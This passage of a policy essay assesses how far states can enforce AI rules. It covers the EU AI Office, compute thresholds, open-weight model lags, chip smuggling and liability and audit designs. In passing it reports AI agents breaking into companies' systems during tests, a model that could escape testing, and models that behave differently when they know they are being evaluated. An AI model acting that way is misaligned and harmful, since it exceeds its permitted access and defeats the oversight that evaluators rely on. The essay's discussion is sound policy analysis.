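The case for patience is fairly strong. The AI Office sent its first requests within three weeks and has moved about as fast as the Commission did against X. It rejected the voluntary documents it considered inadequate, which suggests it read them critically. Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed the code of practice, although Meta has not and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. The office also continues to expand its contacts, and in November it briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on enforcement, recent incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

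Critics think this is too slow for AI. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament who wants a much larger AI Office, said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods do not suit such rapid change (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The same newsletter summarises an investigation in which the New York Times blamed limited staff and money, as well as fears about competitiveness.

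Enforcement can lag behind model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra between the Hugging Face intrusion in July and the reports in December of a planned investigation. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can simply say it has fixed a problem or switched to another model. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also broken into three companies' systems during a test, so the problem extended beyond the two developers under scrutiny.

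The Commission also faces political pressure from the United States. After it announced in July that it was fining Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Commission may hesitate to open cases against two more of them, especially if European agencies want access to those companies' models.

The AI Office looks like a normal young regulator in how it handles a case, but it looks further behind in what it can find out for itself, since the companies or their victims brought the main incidents to light. Touzet expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. By that measure, the office has until early February 2027 to do so, and opening an investigation would be a first step.

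### What the next two years would have to show

If the office is held back only by being new, it should be able to finish at least one case by the end of 2028, preferably while the model concerned is still in use. The decision would have to rest partly on evidence the office gathered or tested itself, because a case built only on the company's own account would show only that the law works against developers who admit violations. The developer would also have to both pay a fine and change how it tests its models.

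An EU court ruling on the research exemption would settle much of the legal uncertainty. If the Commission lost, the ruling would reveal a gap in the law but would not show that AI had become impossible to supervise. Legislators could then close the gap or choose to leave it open.

If the budget includes the 38 extra posts, they would help show whether enforcement is limited by a shortage of money or by technical difficulty. The Commission could publish how many advanced models reach the EU market each year, how many the AI Office evaluates and how long each evaluation takes. If the unit grew but its evaluators were increasingly unable to tell whether a model was behaving differently because it was being tested, that would suggest relative erosion caused by AI.

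Other governments could provide useful comparisons. California's experience could show whether broader reporting duties lead companies to disclose incidents they now keep private. New York's first reports in 2027 will also allow comparison, because a company that reports an incident there but not to the EU would have to explain the difference. If Britain gives its institute legal powers, researchers could see whether developers still share as much with inspectors who can punish them.

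## Which AI rules a state can still enforce alone

Whether a state can enforce an AI rule alone depends mainly on whom the rule covers. Officials can find a hospital that uses AI to read scans and revoke its licence, but they may never learn that someone is running a downloaded model at home.

In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Koonin (2026) thinks states can regulate how employers, banks and hospitals use AI, and have already begun to, but he doubts that any state can restrain the development of more capable models. Nuclear inspectors can visit reactors and enrichment plants, whereas anyone can buy the chips used to develop AI and copy the resulting model file. Countries would also have military and economic reasons to break an agreement, and voters would not give up better medicine and higher productivity for long.

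Koonin considers a plan to supervise AI developers as governments supervise banks. Banks obey because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its model.

Much of this argument concerns control of AI worldwide, but a state can more easily supervise the developers in its own country. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that so few firms build frontier AI that the law can keep track of them "without a massive near-term boost in state capacity". Moving abroad would also be hard for a company that needs huge data centres, American chips and Western customers. Publishing the model is a more realistic way to escape supervision, but the company would be giving away its product.

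Koonin's example of training that officials cannot see is also smaller than a frontier model. He says that training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers looks like weather forecasting from the outside. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Leading models used around 15 trillion tokens in early 2025, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Koonin's model would then need

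6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations,

which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Koonin wants American developers to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents. A government body could read these records and require changes. He objects mainly to requiring approval before release and to the belief that domestic rules can control AI in other countries.

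### Use by known organisations

Rules on AI in hiring, lending and medicine are the easiest to enforce, because employers, banks and hospitals have assets to lose and often need a licence. The regulator needs to know which AI tools they use, for which decisions and with what results. It can often build on existing legal duties. American lenders, for example, must give rejected applicants specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision.

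The rules a state can enforce alone are most likely to fail because nobody checks compliance. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen candidates with automated tools to publish a yearly bias audit. Researchers who checked 391 employers soon afterwards found only 18 published audits. Employers decide whether their software falls under the law, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that hasn't published an audit is breaking the law or is exempt. State auditors later reviewed 32 companies that the city had examined, and found at least 17 possible breaches where the city had found one.

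The city relied largely on complaints, but a rejected applicant seldom knows that software made the decision. A public register of hiring tools would help and would require far less expertise than testing a frontier model. The city's difficulties are therefore better evidence of weak design and effort than of AI exceeding the state's capacity to enforce its rules.

### Release by large developers

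A state can also enforce rules on how large developers release their models, provided they want to do business there. To enforce these rules, the state needs test results, incident reports and access to the models. A developer that sells access to a model through its own servers can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June 2026. But these rules may not keep a dangerous ability out of circulation if another developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model.

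In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index of AI ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its developer published the weights a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

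Other measures give a longer lag. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months on its own index since January 2026, and about six to seven months for cyber ability. An older analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for a public test. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

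If a government holds back a risky model for six months while foreign open-weight developers are three months behind, anyone could get an equivalent model three months before the government approves the original. Punishing a breach takes even longer. The European Commission's case against X took two years, about eight times as long as the three-month lag.

If the United States banned open-weight releases by its own companies, the ban would remove Ergo but not Kimi, a more capable Chinese model. The ban would therefore have little effect on what attackers can download unless China cooperated.

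A release rule can still give organisations time to make repairs, if they have the staff. It is also still useful against harms from popular products, such as a chatbot that gives children dangerous advice, because most families will not install an open-weight model to avoid a safer one.

### Training and internal use

Rules on what happens inside a laboratory are harder to enforce because the public never sees the model. The state has to enforce them through the data centre and the company's managers. A regulator needs to know which models are in training, what tests have found and what the company lets its agents do. It will probably fail by learning these things too late, as the agent intrusions of 2026 showed. A country that hosts neither the company's offices nor its data centres may have no power to inspect anything.

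Regulators could use training compute to decide which laboratories to watch. Caputo explains that researchers had found "scaling laws", which roughly predict a model's performance from the computing power and data used to train it. Officials could therefore expect the most capable models to come from the largest training runs. These runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. A high compute threshold also spares small companies, since only rich ones can afford to cross it.

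Caputo argued in early 2025 that this basis was weakening. Developers were reportedly getting less improvement from scaling up pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, partly because good text was running short. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens. Companies had also begun to build "reasoning" models, which improve their answers by using more computing power when someone asks a question, and a threshold based on training doesn't count that computing power.

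Compute thresholds still have some use despite the real weakness the critique identified. About 18 models were above the EU's threshold in May 2026, few enough for officials to track. Caputo also expected companies to look for new ways to turn computing power into progress, so compute could remain a useful signal even if pretraining matters less.

Efficiency may be a bigger problem in the long run. Ball estimates that algorithms improve by about 400% a year. If developers need a quarter as much compute each year for the same ability, a model that would have taken 10^26 operations needs fewer than 10^25 after about 20 months. It then falls below the EU's threshold but is just as dangerous. Lawmakers could lower the threshold regularly, but the rules would then cover more and more companies.

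Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. The rules would then cover everything a frontier developer builds, including models that only its staff use. This would avoid arguments about when an update becomes a new model. But regulators would still need a way to notice a small company that catches up suddenly, as DeepSeek did.

### The record of chip export controls

States can also control access to computing power by restricting chip sales. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, the longest-running attempt by a government to enforce an AI rule through hardware.

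The agency responsible, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, is small. In 2023 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Its 2025 budget was $191 million, and the White House requested $313 million for the following year, according to the think-tank report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025). CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, about two and a half times the bureau's yearly enforcement budget of about $55 million.

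Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China, a total equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI combined two methods, one based on indictments and press reports of diverted chips and the other on sellers inside China. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. The central assumption is that authorities and journalists discover about 25% of it.

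At that rate, fines may not deter smugglers. US law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of a transaction. Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and resells them at 1.5 to 2 times that price, a markup Epoch AI considers plausible. The profit is $50 million to $100 million, while a 25% chance of a $200 million fine amounts to an expected loss of $50 million. The threat of prison also deters smugglers, but discovery by a journalist does not guarantee a penalty, and CNAS says past smuggling of American technology to China has rarely led to one.

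Prosecutors have become more active. In March 2026 they charged three people at the server company Super Micro Computer in a case involving $2.5 billion in servers. Choudhury's *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (2026) reports that the group alledgedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector. In October, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), they charged a California businessman with smuggling servers worth more than $300 million by using false paperwork and shipping through other countries. These are allegations, but they suggest that investigators can find very large schemes, at least after many of the chips have gone.

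Better records could reveal smuggling sooner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Governments can compare such records much as tax authorities compare buyers' and sellers' reports under a value-added tax. CNAS also suggests software that lets a chip's owner prove the chip is not in China.

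Some of the weakness is political. Former Commerce officials allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). The law also generally allowed Chinese customers to rent controlled chips in foreign data centres until November 2026, when the department brought some remote access under the controls, as a law firm explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

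US export controls have made computing power scarcer in China. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, estimated that even under very generous assumptions, Huawei would produce only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Yet a Chinese company has built a model about three months behind the best closed ones. Export controls can slow a rival and raise its costs, but the United States cannot rely on them to keep a particular AI capability from spreading.

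### What individuals do with open-weight models

A developer cannot monitor how people use an open-weight model on their own computers, and users can often remove its safeguards cheaply. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that one such model had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update.

A state can still exert control through the websites that host models, the companies that rent out chips, and the banks that handle stolen money. Police can use ordinary laws against fraud and hacking whether or not the offender used AI, but they need evidence linking the crime to a person, and they can usually act only after a victim reports it. A ban on owning or altering a model would be much harder to enforce, since officials would have to search private computers to find violations.

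Governments could instead require chips to check what they are running. Ball warns that this would put a security weakness into every AI chip and could let the state watch all AI computing. He cites the Chinese hackers who broke into American phone networks partly through systems the law required for police wiretaps. Such a rule would also push people towards chips without the feature.

### Designs that need fewer officials

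Governments can shift some of the work of enforcement to courts, insurers, private auditors, employees or the developers themselves.

Under liability law, people harmed by an AI system can sue the developer, so the state does not have to find every breach. In the 1960s, American courts made manufacturers more responsible for defective products through similar lawsuits. This approach suits the incidents of 2026 because the harmed companies were identifiable. Even Ball, who would protect developers from lawsuits over misuse by customers, would hold them liable if a model escaped from a test and harmed outsiders.

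But lawsuits come after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns. Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half the money paid out in lawsuits, compared with 85% under a federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

Compulsory insurance would help ensure victims get paid, and it would give insurers a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Insurers of steam boilers began doing this in the nineteenth century. But they had many explosions to learn from, and AI insurers have almost no data on catastrophic losses. When American liability became hard to predict in the 1980s, some vaccine makers and day-care centres could not get insurance at all.

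Ball's own proposal relies on licensed private auditors:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards.
2. A developer that volunteers chooses one of them, which audits it every year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers' misuse, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. If an auditor ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence. All its clients then lose their protection.

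The last step is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient auditor, since each developer would depend on the others' good behaviour. But a government might hesitate to use it if one auditor certified most of the industry. The commission would also need enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat shows why it matters who chooses the auditor. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 on a trial that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Ball's plan would let developers choose their auditors, because he wants auditors to compete and try new methods. Random assignment among several licensed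 auditors would keep some variety in methods and remove the incentive to please the client.

Fees on developers can pay for regulators with the skills to check such work. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and reviews became faster. A unit of 160 AI specialists costing €250,000 each would need €40 million a year, or €4 million from each of ten developers, which is less than Anthropic spends on its staff in a day. The main weakness is that companies may gain influence over an agency they finance. They can also contest the fee in court. Meta and TikTok won such a case in 2025 over the Commission's method for calculating its platform fee.

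Whistleblower laws can help officials learn what happens inside a laboratory, where they have few other sources. The US securities regulator pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. CNAS reports that the regulator has paid informants more than $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. CNAS recommends a similar scheme to reward people who report chip smuggling.

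Such rewards would not work well with small fines. Under California's cap of $1 million per violation, an employee could receive at most $300,000 for reporting one violation. That is less than a quarter of what Anthropic spends on its average employee in a year, and an employee who reported a violation might never work in the industry again. Larger penalties and protection from dismissal would both help, but not much if automation left few employees to report anything.

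Finally, the law can require a developer to prove that it followed the rules. Since 1962, American drug makers have had to show that a new drug works before they can sell it. If missing evidence counted against the developer, so that proof was no longer an obstacle, the regulator's chance of imposing a fine in the earlier example would double from 12.5% to 25%.

Proving that a general-purpose model is safe is much harder than proving that a drug treats one disease. Koonin doubts that safety tests before release can work, because people can use a model in many ways and the technology changes fast. It would be more practical to require developers to prove only that they ran the promised tests, kept the logs and acted on warnings. This would make skipped tests easier to punish, but it would not show whether the tests were any good.

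### Ranking the rules

The table ranks the four kinds of rule by how well one state could enforce them. It rates countries that host frontier developers separately from those that do not, because the difference is largest for internal use. For a country without frontier developers, the last two rows swap, since its police can at least arrest people who commit crimes on its territory. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above.

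| Rule covers | Country that hosts developers | Other countries | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by known organisations | High | High | A register of AI tools and their results |
| Release by large developers | High for the company's own model, but only for months against equivalent open-weight ones | Medium, or high with a large market | Developer must prove it did the required tests |
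| Training and internal use | Medium, because the company holds the evidence | Low | Whistleblower rewards and liability for escaped models |
| Individuals using open-weight models | Low, except for punishing crimes afterwards | Low, with the same exception | Better cyber defence and police work |
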